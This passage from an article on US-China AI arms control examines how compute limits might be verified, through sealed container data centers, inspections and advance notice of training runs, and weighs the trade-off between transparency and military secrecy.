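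Harack and colleagues also suggest a way to monitor military chips without revealing where they are. Inspectors from both countries would examine a small data center inside a shipping container and seal it. The army could then take it anywhere, while devices inside kept reporting that nobody had opened it and that the chips were following the rules. If the signal stopped for too long, the army would have to bring the container back for inspection. The two governments could agree to run only finished models in the containers and to do all major training at large sites known to both sides.

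They call the idea highly speculative and describe a way to defeat it. An enemy could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and calculate where the containers were from the exact time each one's sensors registered it. Repairs would also be awkward, because opening a container would require another inspection. Most importantly, such a system would let China confirm that a military model was an approved one, but probably not whether an officer had considered its advice.

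### The trade-off between transparency and security

American officials would have a reason to refuse many of these checks even if they meant to keep every promise. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the access a government needs to be sure of a rival's compliance can also reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the government could exploit in a war. Iraq's leader Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him.

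How bad the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. Daley cites a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so outsiders can count them without entering them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and an inspector has to enter the factory to find out which. A big AI cluster is visible from outside, like a silo, but inspectors would need inside access to learn how it is used, as with a fermenter. To check whether a training run had stayed below a limit, Chinese inspectors might ask how the chips were connected and how busy they were. The answers could also reveal how quickly the United States could gather computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did national-security work.

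Daley adds that in AI, solving one part of this problem can make another part worse. If China developed better software for analyzing inspection data, it could detect smaller violations, but it could also infer more American secrets from the same data, perhaps years later with tools not yet invented. Washington would respond by providing less data, which would leave China less certain of American compliance. Critics of the agreement in Beijing could use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which would make Washington more afraid of spying and could make an agreement harder to reach.

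Privacy-preserving methods, such as the neutral data center of Harack and colleagues, are meant to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else. They are convincing for a single test on equipment that both countries trust, since an answer of only "yes" or "no" gives away very little. But a long series of such answers could reveal how often a laboratory trains new models, especially if China combined them with satellite images and news of who was hiring. Daley says researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited tasks, which is far from proving that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

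Espionage could also weaken the American objection. As Harack and colleagues point out, an inspection gives away no secrets if the rival's spies already know everything it would reveal. But American officials would rarely know what Chinese intelligence had, and would probably prefer not to confirm it.

Another reply is that the two countries can start with modest steps that reveal almost nothing, such as the channel for AI incidents they agreed on in September. Such steps largely avoid the trade-off, but only because they check little. Beijing would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack if Washington reported it through the channel, but if Washington stayed silent, Beijing could not tell whether an incident had occurred.

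Daley considers a stronger arrangement in which each country would announce very large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. Both could keep developing AI, so an honest government would give up only secrecy. This might appeal to the two countries if both feared a surprise. It would appeal much less to the United States if American leaders thought a short lead in AI could become permanent, because advance notice would help China catch up.

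The two governments could also test inspection methods together before agreeing on any limits. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for detecting nuclear explosions, and its methods later became part of the verification system for the 1996 test ban. American and Chinese engineers could hide a training run on a cluster that held no secrets and see whether the sensors detected it. The nuclear experts took two decades, which Daley thinks is far too slow for AI.
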